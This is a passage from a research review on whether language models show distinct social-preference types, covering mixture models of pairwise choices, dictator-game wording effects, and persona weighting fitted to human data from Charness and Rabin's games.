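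This kind of dependence can create apparent types where none exist. Suppose a model gives on the first of ten menus with probability 0.5 and then repeats its first answer on the other nine. Half the conversations end with ten gifts and half with none, so the variance is 25, higher than for the two real types above. Fitting a mixture model would yield two perfectly consistent types of equal size. Yet every conversation began with the same logits, and one random draw determined all ten answers, so the last nine add no information.

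Wang and colleagues collected long conversations of this sort elsewhere in their study. Each model divided 100 points between itself and another player 25 times, at varying exchange rates, with the earlier rounds left in the prompt. They repeated this 100 times per model and scored each conversation for consistency, with 1 meaning that some utility function could explain all 25 choices. The models' average scores ranged from 0.968 to 0.999. When all 25 decisions were put into one prompt, Llama's average fell from 0.968 to 0.756 and Qwen's from 0.994 to 0.889, so the format alone can change how coherent a model appears. Because each conversation is scored separately, the scores don't show whether the same utility function would fit all 100, which someone fitting a mixture model would need to know.

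Reasoning before answering can have a similar effect within a single response. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the current British head of state and first writes a sentence stating the year. If it samples 2021 instead of 2024, it may name a different person. Similarly, a model that sees ten menus at once might begin with "I will split as equally as possible" in some runs and "I will maximise my own payoff" in others, then apply that rule to every menu. Each run would look like a subject with a definite type. If each menu came in a new conversation, the model would draw a new rule each time, and the extra variance would disappear.

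Some evidence suggests that reasoning makes choices more rigid. Zhang and colleagues examined the reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in experiments with many rounds. It often responded to uncertainty by settling on one quantity and repeating it, and in many of the experiments the runs that did this most also matched the human distribution worst. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, κ and position bias both increased in all four, so the added rigidity may reflect something other than preferences about payoffs.

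A researcher can check whether a conversation's apparent type existed before its first answer by replacing that answer with the opposite one and continuing. A model with a stable type would answer the remaining menus as before, while one that was only following its first answer would switch. Different runs may still bring out different preference orderings in a single model, but high variance across conversations is not enough to show this.

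## Several preference orderings inside one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a single model's answers are best described by several preference orderings. They note that models often choose in circles, usually picking A over B, B over C and C over A. Researchers normally treat this as noise around one ordering. Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer follows a consistent ordering, which can vary between answers. They are describing the model's choices and make no claim about what happens inside it.

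### How consistent orderings produce a cycle

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option i a score θ_i and assumes that a chooser picks i over j with probability

P(i over j) = exp(θ_i) / [exp(θ_i) + exp(θ_j)]

This is the logit rule with scores in place of utilities. The option with the higher score wins more than half the time, so the majority choices cannot form a cycle.

A mixture of orderings can produce one. Suppose a third of choosers are selfish, a third inequity-averse (α = −0.5, β = 0.6) and a third pure efficiency-seekers. They choose between each pair of allocations in the table below, which also gives each type's utility.

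| Allocation (own, other) | Selfish | Inequity-averse | Efficiency-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: (1000, 0) | 1000 | 400 | 500 |
| Y: (480, 480) | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| Z: (470, 550) | 470 | 430 | 510 |

The selfish type ranks three allocations X > Y > Z, the inequity-averse type Y > Z > X, and the efficiency-seeking type Z > X > Y. If the types are equally common, two thirds of choosers prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, although no individual's preferences are circular. Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785. A language model that adopted one of the three rankings at random before each answer would produce the same proportions.

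Mixtures can explain only fairly weak cycles. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "X over Y", "Y over Z" and "Z over X", so in every mixture of rankings

P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) + P(Z over X) ≤ 2

The example is exactly at this limit. If a model made each of the three choices 90 percent of the time, the sum would be 2.7, which no mixture of orderings could produce. According to *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, choice probabilities for up to five options fit some mixture if and only if they satisfy this inequality for every triple, in both directions.

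### Fitting the mixture

Chawla and colleagues tested seven models with published weights on four sets of 50 options. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each set contains 1,225 pairs, and they gave every model each pair in four wordings and both orders, several times each.

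The mixture model treats an answer as the result of three steps. The chooser first draws a component k with probability π_k. With probability c_k it then tosses a coin, which allows for models that decline to judge and pick at random. Otherwise it follows the Bradley-Terry rule with that component's own scores. Altogether,

P(i over j) = sum over k of π_k × [c_k/2 + (1 − c_k) × exp(θ_ik) / (exp(θ_ik) + exp(θ_jk))]

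The researchers allowed up to five components and used a Dirichlet process prior, which favours putting most of the weight on a few of them. They estimated the parameters with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws sets of parameter values in proportion to their probability given the data and the prior. They summarise the weights π_k with an effective number of components, which is the exponential of the weights' entropy. This number is 2 for two equally weighted components and about 2.6 for weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent.

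| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

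In 19 of the 28 cases, the effective number is clearly above one. Asterisks mark the four fits in which the sampling did not converge properly. Values close to five also need caution because five was the maximum. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four components well but was less accurate with five. Those simulations followed the mixture model's own assumptions, so they don't show how many components it would find if the assumptions were wrong. The theory is also incomplete. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices almost always determine a two-component mixture when there are at least five options, but many other cases remain open.

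On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 has one preference ordering, which protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Human answers to the same dilemmas split into three components. The largest, with 59 percent of the weight, resembles Gemma 4's ordering (rank correlation 0.68). The second, with 26 percent, protects doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 3 has two components, and neither fits either description.

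A city's population is a matter of fact, so the factual questions can be used to check what a component means. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 ranks it third among the 50 cities in two components, with weights of 29 and 12 percent, and 41st in its dominant component. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral dilemmas. But the mixture model treats both the same way, and OLMo 3 has twice as many effective components for city populations as for moral dilemmas. Finding several components is therefore not enough to show that a model has several sets of values.

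To check for overfitting, the researchers withheld a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture did as well as or better than a single Bradley-Terry ordering, with or without coin tosses. The improvements, which they plot without giving figures, were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the fits for jokes and populations have close to one component. But by their own estimates, five of the seven models have more than one component for jokes, and four do for populations. The extra components apparently did little to improve prediction there.

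### What a component is attached to

In this mixture, the model draws a new component for every comparison, so the weights are shares of answers, not of subjects. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) introduces almost the same equations but attaches each ordering to a type of user, which is closer to how economists think of preference types.

The data cannot confirm that components switch from one answer to the next, because the researchers fitted the mixture to the total number of times each option beat each other option across all wordings, orders and repetitions. Half the wordings assigned the model a role, such as "professional comedian". If a model had one ordering when given a role and another when not, the totals would look the same as if it had switched at random. This is a realistic possibility, since *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective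 Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that the choice of prompt can activate or suppress a preference, and that a prompt which favours the first option when the model compares names tends to do so for cities too.

When a model answers without reasoning, every answer to a fixed prompt is sampled from the same logits, so the answers can differ without the model switching between preference orderings. A reasoning model, though, might consider different things in different runs. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for the mixture components in the reasoning text, which would test this.

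Components also do not carry over between domains. The researchers fitted each domain separately, so nothing connects a model's first component for jokes with its first component for moral dilemmas.

The orderings also can't be matched to social-preference types. None of the four tasks involves a payoff to the chooser, so α and β are undefined, and a selfish ordering could not appear. The moral dilemmas come closest, but they are about which strangers' lives matter more. One could fit the same mixture to choices between allocations like X, Y and Z and compare each component's scores with the utilities in the table, but no published study appears to have done this.

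### Other explanations for inconsistent choices

Some cycles arise by chance. If a model is indifferent between three options, each of the three majority choices is effectively a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites evidence that models' cycles are more common among options of similar quality. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) summarises research that found the same tendency in people, and found that serious violations are rare once researchers allow for noise in the answers.

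Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise was enough, using a condition stricter than the absence of cycles. If i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i should beat k at least as often as the higher of those two rates. This is called strong stochastic transitivity. They measured the average shortfall from it in three steps:

1. Rank the options by their average win rate.
2. Fit a rising curve that predicts how often one option beats another from the difference in their average win rates.
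3. Simulate 1,000 data sets from the curve and see how large a shortfall chance alone produces.

The models' shortfalls were larger than chance would explain in nearly all cases. They were still too large when the researchers repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, so pooling different prompts cannot fully explain them. But the researchers did not refit the mixture within those combinations, so the number of components may still partly reflect the prompts.

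The number of components does not predict the size of the shortfall either. On half-lives, OLMo 3 has one component and its typical shortfall exceeds the chance level by 0.077, while DeepSeek-R1 has about four components and exceeds it by only 0.021. Something other than a mixture of orderings must explain at least some of the inconsistency.

Uneven noise could make a single preference ordering look like several. Suppose a model has precise estimates of the populations of cities A and B but only a rough estimate of C's. It might choose A over B 99 percent of the time, B over C 57 percent and A over C 63 percent. The ranking is A, B, C throughout, but strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 99 percent. The test assumes that all options are equally noisy, so it would count these choices as evidence against a single ordering. The mixture has a coin-toss rate for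 each component but not for each option, so it could use an extra component to represent the uncertainty about C. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their method cannot distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

The labels may matter too. The prompts identified the two options by random letters, which the published algorithm draws once per pair and keeps for every wording and order. If a model favours the letter A, the option with that letter gains an advantage in every comparison of that pair. This could produce shortfalls in all eight combinations, but it could not explain the better predictions for withheld pairs, because a label effect in one pair does not help predict the letters in another.

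A single fixed rule can also produce circular preferences. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, tested 20 models with published weights on gambles designed to reveal such a rule. One set includes a 7/24 chance of $5.00, an 8/24 chance of $4.75 and a 9/24 chance of $4.50. Someone who ignores differences of 1/24 in the chance of winning picks the larger prize, and so prefers the first gamble to the second and the second to the third. But the 2/24 difference between the first and third is large enough for this person to notice, so they prefer the third. The models' choices formed cycles in 330 of 6,000 triples, and 222 of those cycles ran in the direction this rule predicts.

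Song and colleagues also used the inequality above to test directly whether a mixture of orderings could explain the choices. At a temperature of 1, the models passed in about 89 percent of cases, although Gemma 3 27B failed most of the time. Passing is weak evidence for a mixture, because sufficiently noisy choices always pass. Suppose a model's logits favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X by 1.2 each. At a temperature of 1, it makes each choice 77 percent of the time, and the three probabilities sum to 2.31, which fails the test. At a temperature of 2, the same circular logits give 65 percent for each choice and a sum of 1.94, which passes.

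When Song and colleagues showed 12 of the models their own ten most recent choices before each new one, the average number of passes fell from 26.4 to 16.7 out of 30. Chawla and colleagues asked for each comparison separately, so earlier answers cannot have had this effect in their study. Their study therefore rules out several simple explanations, but not uneven noise or a circular rule. The mixture's predictive gains don't rule out these two either, because the mixture was compared only with single-ordering models.

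### Neutral wordings in the dictator game

The dictator game is a natural way to test whether different wordings bring out different social-preference types in one model. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and an early 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, divide a sum between themselves and another participant. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction and ran each ten times at a temperature of 1, giving up to 100 answers per model and condition.

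They also compared eight system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. One was empty, three were short, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four were long prompts from DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. In separate runs, they used eight amounts and eight units, including litres of water.

Most models' answers centred on an equal split, which is more than people give on average. Short system prompts had little effect on any model except Mixtral. The long system prompts from DeepSeek and Grok each made several models more generous. Einwiller and colleagues are inconsistent about which models changed. They list DeepSeek and Llama among those that became more generous, but also write that Llama's splits did not change significantly and that DeepSeek stayed close to an equal split in all settings. Gemini's splits varied a great deal across the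 neutral wordings, and it gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin".

These results don't establish whether the answers shift smoothly or fall into separate groups. Einwiller and colleagues do not test for groups, and they present the results as plots of quantiles, which can hide separate peaks. The plots also combine the ten wordings. Suppose 70 of a model's answers split the money equally and 30 give everything away. Each wording might produce both answers, or seven wordings might always produce the equal split while the other three always give everything away. Comparing answers within each wording would distinguish these two cases.

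Even two clear groups of gifts would not prove that there are two types, because small shifts in β around one half could produce them. A researcher would need to estimate weights for each wording, using menus at several prices, and check whether they form groups. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, which is harder to fit into the three standard types. With linear preferences, those choices imply α of at least one half, so these models would be putting at least as much weight on the other person's payoff as on their own, even when behind.

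Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) came closer to the necessary design in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games, kept each game's payoff structure the same across descriptions, and had models answer each one at many payoff levels. They then used some of the descriptions to fit a linear rule that predicts a model's action from the payoffs, and compared its performance on a new description with that of a rule fitted directly to that description. Their measure of the difference runs from 0, where the two rules perform identically, to 1. Across four models, it averaged 0.525 for the dictator game and 0.052 for choices between lotteries. Asking the models to reason first slightly raised the dictator-game figure.

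These figures show that a rule estimated from one set of wordings often fails for another, but they don't show that the difference in money is large. Averaged over the games, adding the description to the payoffs explained only another 3 to 8 percent of the variance in choices. Dong and colleagues measure how far the rules differ, but not whether they form groups. Fitting a mixture to all 40 descriptions, with each treated as a subject, would address whether they do.

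A change in what the prompt asks can have a larger effect. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a standard test of how people trade off their own payoff against someone else's, with nine possible allocations per item. Most models scored similarly whether they chose for themselves or predicted what others would prefer. GPT-5.4 moved from self-interested to prosocial between the two prompts, so the type a researcher assigned it would depend on which prompt they used.

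## Types assigned by instruction and weighted to match people

Researchers can instruct a model to act as a selfish, inequity-averse or efficiency-seeking agent, though most of the experiments so far did not. To simulate people, economists write a persona for each type, then look for the mix of personas whose choices best match human data. The resulting percentages look like type shares, but they measure how much weight each persona needs for the mix to match that data.

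### One sentence for each type

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2026), Horton, Filippas and Manning had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model of unspecified version play six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games. At a temperature of 1, each model played each game 100 times without a persona and 100 times with each of three personas: "You only care about fairness between players", "You only care about the total payoff of both players" and "You only care about your own payoff". The first three models date from 2024, and newer models had overtaken all four by the time the paper appeared in February 2026.

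The table shows how many of Charness and Rabin's participants chose the left-hand allocation, and what someone following each instruction exactly would choose.

| Menu (own, other) | People choosing left | Fairness persona | Total-payoff persona | Own-payoff persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (375, 750) | 52% | left | right | left |
| (600, 300) or (500, 700) | 67% | right | right | left |
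| (700, 200) or (600, 600) | 27% | right | right | left |
| (200, 800) or (0, 0) | 100% | right | left | left |
| (800, 0) or (400, 400) | 78% | right | tie | left |
| (400, 400) or (400, 750) | 31% | left | right | tie |

Without a persona, the models did not behave like the participants, who split on every menu but one. Llama tended to favour its own payoff, and the other three tended to favour the larger total. All four models were almost certainly trained on Charness and Rabin's paper, but they still did not reproduce its results.

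When given a persona, the models nearly always did what the instruction implied. One of the exceptions was the choice between (200, 800) and (0, 0), where choosing (0, 0) is spiteful because it destroys 1,000 to close a gap of 600. A model with the fairness persona should choose (0, 0), but DeepSeek and Llama did not.

Horton and colleagues count this as a failure, though whether it is one depends on what "fairness" means. A maximin chooser, who cares about whoever has least, would take (200, 800), and many people would call that fair. An inequity-averse chooser might take it too. Under the utility function used here, (200, 800) is worth 200 + 600α, so only someone with α below −1/3 prefers that both players get nothing, and none of the human participants did. The fairness persona is more extreme than most inequity-averse people because the instruction gives it no reason to value its own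 payoff.

The other successes also provide only limited evidence about preferences. Each instruction states what to maximise, so the games mainly test whether the model can add or compare a few numbers and follow the prompt.

### Finding the mix that matches people

Horton and colleagues then asked what combination of the three personas would best reproduce the human choices. Let v_E(g), v_I(g) and v_S(g) be the fractions of total-payoff, fairness and own-payoff agents that chose left in game g, and h(g) the fraction of people who did. The researchers chose weights w that minimise

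sum over g of [w_E v_E(g) + w_I v_I(g) + w_S v_S(g) − h(g)]²

with no weight below zero and the three weights summing to one. They did this separately for each model.

| Model | Total-payoff persona | Fairness persona | Own-payoff persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 0% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 0% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 44% | 0% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 10% | 53% |

The human data are the same in every row, so the differences must come from the models. One tie could account for most of them. On the menu (400, 400) or (400, 750), the own-payoff persona earns 400 either way. Suppose that all the personas otherwise follow their instructions exactly, and that the total-payoff persona splits the 800 evenly when the totals are equal, as GPT-4o's did. If the own-payoff persona always takes (400, 750), only the fairness persona can account for the 31 percent of people who took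 (400, 400). The best weights are then 37, 10 and 54 percent, within a point of GPT-4o's. If the own-payoff persona always takes (400, 400), they are 49, 0 and 51 percent, which are Llama's. GPT-4o's 10 percent for fairness may therefore reflect how its selfish persona broke a tie. (The paper prints the human figure for this menu as 68 percent, apparently the share who took the other option. The published weights fit the 31 percent that Charness and Rabin reported.)

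The mix also cannot reproduce how people respond to the amount they must give up to help someone, whatever its weights, because each persona cares about only one thing. On three of the menus, (600, 300) or (500, 700); (700, 200) or (600, 600); and (800, 0) or (400, 400), only GPT-4o's own-payoff persona should choose left. Any mix must therefore predict the same percentage choosing left on all three, which is 53 percent with GPT-4o's weights. Among people, 67, 27 and 78 percent chose left. Someone with β = 0.35 gives up 100 so that the other person gains 400, but won't give up 400 for the same gain.

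Horton and colleagues tested the weights on new games, using Charness and Rabin's two-stage games. Player A either accepts a given allocation or lets player B choose between two others, and B decides without knowing what A did. For each model, the researchers drew 100 agents according to the weights and had each one play every game five times in both roles. The mean squared error in predicting the human percentages fell from 0.182 for models without personas to 0.094 for the weighted agents. This is a large improvement, but the typical error was still about 31 percentage points, down from about 43. The researchers did not test a mix with arbitrary weights, so some of the gain may come from using several personas rather than from the weights themselves.

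### Why a weight is not a type share

In the human studies, a mixture model is fitted to the full list of choices each subject made, whereas the weights above come from six totals, one for each game. Two of the games were played in Barcelona and four in Berkeley, so nobody made all six choices, and the data cannot show whether people who were generous in one game were also generous in another.

The researchers also fixed the three types in advance, so the weights cannot reveal an unexpected type. The own-payoff persona received more than half the weight in all four models, but many of the people it stands in for may be mildly altruistic, as in the human studies with fixed types.

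The weights also don't describe language models. GPT-4o favoured the larger total when it had no persona, so the 53 percent weight on its own-payoff persona doesn't mean that it is selfish 53 percent of the time. A mixture model fitted to the choices of 100 agents drawn with these weights would find a selfish group of about 53, because the researchers gave about that many agents the own-payoff persona. To estimate the share of each type in a population of models, researchers would need choices whose pattern they had not specified in the prompts.

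### Caesar, Confucius and the danger of a good fit

Manning and Horton (2026) generalize this approach in *General Social Agents* and give two versions. In the selection version, the researcher writes a list of personas and finds the best weights, as above. In the construction version, the researcher writes one template with blanks for numbers, such as how much weight to put on one's own payoff and how strongly to dislike inequality. A search algorithm adjusts the numbers until the agents' choices match the human data.

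They applied the construction version to Charness and Rabin's games, with parameters for efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion, and fitted several games at once. In a preregistered experiment, the resulting agents predicted new participants' choices substantially better than the model without instructions did. Numerical parameters could in principle solve the problem with prices, since an agent with an intermediate weight can help when helping costs little and refuse when it costs a lot. But a number in a prompt is an instruction, and it equals the α or β behind the agent's choices only if the model applies it as written. Checking this requires estimating the weights from those choices.

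Their most detailed tests apply the selection version to a game about strategic reasoning. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. The types here are depths of reasoning rather than preferences, but the lesson about weights applies to both.

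GPT-4o without instructions asked for 19 in 87 percent of runs, while 74 percent of the 108 human players spread their requests over 17, 18 and 19. Manning and Horton wrote ten personas, most of which describe how many steps ahead an agent thinks, and chose weights to match the human requests. They measured the remaining mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

sum over requests x of P(x) × log[P(x) / Q(x)]

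where P(x) is the share of people who made request x and Q(x) is the share of agents who did. It is zero for a perfect match and grows as the agents neglect requests that people often make. The weighted personas lowered it from 2.7 to 0.3. They also did well on two variants of the game that had played no part in the fitting, lowering it from 0.93 to 0.15 on one and from 0.95 to 0.28 on the other.

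For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with personas unrelated to the game. Given 20 historical figures, the algorithm put 89 percent of the weight on Julius Caesar and 10 percent on Confucius. Given the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, it put all the weight on one type. These mixes barely improved the fit to the original game, with divergences of 2.16 and 2.36, and on both variants they did worse than GPT-4o without instructions.

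A third set contained ten agents, each told to pick one particular number. It matched the human data perfectly, because the algorithm could give the agent that always picks 17 a weight of 32 percent, the share of people who picked 17. But it failed on both variants, since these agents pick the same numbers whatever the rules are. The same could happen with dictator games. A persona that always picks the left-hand option could help match the human totals on a set of menus, but its weight would not predict people's choices once someone swapped the two sides.

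Even the successful weights can't be read as shares of people who reason to a given depth, because agents with the most heavily weighted personas can change depth from one decision to the next. The largest weight, 47 percent, went to a persona that varies between one, two and three steps, and the next largest, 34 percent, went to one that varies between zero and five.

The weighted agents do predict people's choices well, though. Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games by changing the range of numbers, the bonus and the rule for earning it, then drew 1,500 at random. The final data cover 4,249 people and 1,490 games. The agents, whose weights still came from the original 108 players, assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without instructions, 1.38 times as much as the game-theoretic equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a standard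 model of limited reasoning did.

This is good evidence that the personas capture something about how people play such games. Sampling the games at random also protects against choosing favourable tests. But predictive success cannot establish what the weights mean, because the predictions also depend on what GPT-4o has learned about human behaviour.

### Reweighting ready-made personas

Many researchers simulate people with large libraries of general-purpose personas, which describe someone's age, work, opinions and habits but say little about how they divide money. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (November 2026), Na, Zhu and colleagues tested whether weights learned on some games could improve such libraries on other games. They used personas from Nvidia's Nemotron collection, the Twin-2K-500 survey and the American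 National Election Studies (ANES). GPT-5-mini played all the roles.

The reweighting works in four steps:

1. Simulate the games in a learning set and pool the simulated and human outcomes.
2. Cut the outcomes into four ranges at their quartiles.
3. Give each simulated outcome a weight equal to the human share of its range divided by the simulated share, after adding one observation to each range. Keep the weight between 0.25 and 4, and move all the weights towards equality if a few outcomes dominate.
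4. Apply the rule to simulations of new games, with rules and participants that were not in the learning set.

If a range contains 40 percent of human outcomes but only 20 percent of simulated ones, each simulated outcome in that range counts about double. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human outcomes on the new games, before and after reweighting. This is the average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move for their distribution to match the human one.

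| Game | Nemotron | Twin-2K-500 | ANES | Best single-feature profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 0.261 → 0.257 | 0.227 → 0.227 | 0.273 → 0.265 | 0.149 |
| Three-player bargaining | 0.308 → 0.269 | 0.333 → 0.321 | 0.316 → 0.300 | 0.167 |
| Variants of the 11–20 game | 0.127 → 0.089 | 0.129 → 0.097 | 0.165 → 0.107 | 0.067 |

Reweighting clearly helped only in the last game, where it removed 25 to 35 percent of the mismatch. It made almost no difference in the public goods game, and the improvements in bargaining were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

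These weights resemble type shares even less than the earlier ones do, because they apply to outcomes. In the public goods game, an outcome is a group's earnings relative to what it would have earned if everyone or no one had contributed, so a weight of 2 doesn't apply to any particular persona or preference.

The last column of the table shows an approach that worked better. Na and colleagues had a language model read records of how people played earlier games and score each person from 0 to 10 on features taken from the research literature. They then gave GPT-5-mini one feature at a time, with the evidence for the score, and kept the feature that brought the simulations closest to human behaviour. For public goods games, that feature was how sharply a person cuts contributions after others free ride or behave badly, which is close to what economists call conditional cooperation. A measure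 of sensitivity to being worse off than others, based partly on Fehr and Schmidt's theory, helped somewhat less on the new games. Scores for how often a person makes promises or pays to reward others made the simulations worse.

Describing what people did in similar games therefore helped more than describing who they were, though the libraries also came from different populations, which may explain part of the difference. The benefit did not carry over reliably to different games: simulations of the public goods game were much less accurate with profiles from the 11–20 variants than with no profile.

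Matching the overall distribution can also hide errors in individual games. For the 11–20 variants, the researchers pooled games with the same kind of bonus. When they compared each simulated request with human choices in the same game, GPT-5-mini did better without a profile. With profiles, the simulated population requested each number about as often as people did overall, but in the wrong games. Weights fitted to pooled dictator-game choices could similarly match people's overall generosity while predicting it on the wrong menus.

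### Variation between personas and between calls

Unlike repeated draws from one prompt, personas can create lasting differences because they change the prompt. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, November 2026) measured both kinds of variation.

They built 1,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey. Each persona listed 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts about their life, and how far they identified with 21 values such as equal treatment or following rules. GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions about trust, politics, immigration and similar subjects as each persona, three times over. Every question went into a separate call without any history, so no answer could influence another. For each question, the researchers split the variance of the answers into a part between personas and a part between repeated calls to the same persona.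 The share of the first part is the intraclass correlation:

variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance between calls)

The intraclass correlation averaged 0.825, so 82.5 percent of the variance lay between personas and 17.5 percent between calls. The three answers were identical in 58 percent of cases. The intraclass correlation is also the correlation between two answers from the same persona to the same question. By the formula for correlated draws given earlier, three calls to one persona provide about as much information about the population as 1.13 calls to different personas. A study with 1,000 personas and three calls each has 3,000 answers to a question, but they provide about as much information about the population as 1,130 answers from different personas.

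The correlation depends on the personas as well as on the model. For interest in politics, it was only 0.645, although repeated answers matched 92 percent of the time. In the main study, nearly 89 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers to this question were "Quite interested", so the personas hardly differed and a few random changes accounted for much of the small variance. If three personas each followed a one-sentence instruction perfectly, the correlation would be 1 on any menu where they chose differently.

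Running a persona ten times produces a group far more uniform than ten real people who fit the same description. In the main study, with 14,000 respondents, the 31 attributes explained 19 percent of the variance in real people's answers. The other 81 percent came from everything the attributes leave out, including errors in answering. The variance between repeated calls to GPT-5-mini was only 12 percent as large as this unexplained human variance.

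For a mixture model, a persona also has to be consistent across different questions. Suchecki and Florès examined this with the participation ratio, which they computed from the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations between the 15 questions:

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

This measure of how independent the answers are equals 15 if answers to different questions are unrelated and 1 if they all move together. It was 9.7 for the real respondents and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. A persona's answers to some questions therefore predict its other answers better than a person's would. A mixture model fitted to these personas could assign them to types with high confidence, even if the people they were based on were much harder to classify.

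Those types would depend heavily on how the personas are worded. On whether the government should reduce income differences, the equal-treatment attribute accounted for 67 percent of the variation that the attributes could predict in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 14 percent in people's. Removing the three most influential attributes for each question from the prompts cut the variation that the persona explained by almost half. These results cover only survey opinions, where no money is at stake, and the repeated calls were made only to GPT-5-mini. Running the same design with dictator menus would show whether personas that never mention money differ as consistently in α and β.

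## Recovering preferences from 24 instructed personas

Researchers who write a persona know what it is supposed to want, so they can use it to check a method for estimating preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, wrote 24 preference profiles and gave each one to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They estimated how much weight each agent put on its own payoff, the other player's payoff, the gap between the two payoffs, and the environment, once from its choices in three games and once from its choices in 15 tests.

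### The profiles and the games

Most of the 24 personas combine several motives, whereas Horton and colleagues' personas each have one. For example, one prompt tells the model to care about both its own material well-being and equality, and to give up some material well-being for enough equality. The prompts contain no numbers. One of the 24 personas is indifferent to everything, and a separate control condition has no persona.

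The model plays three games with a scripted partner. Each game lasts one to five rounds, and both players pick a number from 0 to 10 in every round. The first game is a two-player public goods game. The second is the collective-risk dilemma, where players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall below a threshold. The third is the common-pool resource dilemma, where they draw on a shared stock that can run out. The prompt gives the partner's rule, so a low contribution can't come from a wrong guess about how the partner behaves.

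Choices also change an environmental score, which never adds to anyone's earnings. In some versions of the public goods game, contributing harms the environment, so an agent that cares about its partner and one that cares about the environment should make opposite choices. The researchers collected up to 1,400 plays of each game for every combination of model and persona.

### The utility function

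Let m be the weight on money, a the share of that weight that goes to the partner's payoff, q the weight on the payoff gap and e the weight on the environment. Utility is

U = {m × [(1 − a) × own + a × other] − q × |own − other| + e × environment} / 10

where m + |q| + e = 1. A positive q means the agent dislikes gaps, and a negative q means it likes them. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens each player receives per round, only fixes the units.

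Ignoring the environment, the weight on the other's payoff is α = a − q/m when behind and β = a + q/m when ahead. Three of the profiles therefore match the types used so far:

| Instructed to care about | m | a | q | α | β | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Selfish |
| Own and others' payoffs equally | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Efficiency-seeking |
| Own payoff and equality | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | Inequity-averse |

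This utility function can't represent every type. Adding the two weights gives α + β = 2a, and a cannot be negative, so the function excludes anyone who dislikes being behind more than being ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought was true of most people. The function also excludes the behindness-averse students in Zurich, whose weights were both negative.

### From utility to choice

The researchers call their full model the Preference-Behavior Model. It adds five ways in which an agent can depart from perfect planning:

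1. Discounting. The agent values an action by the utility it adds this round plus d times the best value it can still reach afterwards. At d = 1, later rounds count fully, and at d = 0 they don't count.
2. One-step planning. With probability w, the agent ignores later rounds altogether for that decision.
3. Choice precision. The agent chooses by the logit rule with precision s.
4. Repetition. The agent adds a bonus r to its previous action, which makes it more likely to repeat itself, or to switch if r is negative.
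5. Lapses. With probability ε, the agent picks one of the 11 numbers at random.

Let Q(x) be the value of action x, and let R(x) be 1 if x repeats the previous action and 0 otherwise. The third and fourth steps give

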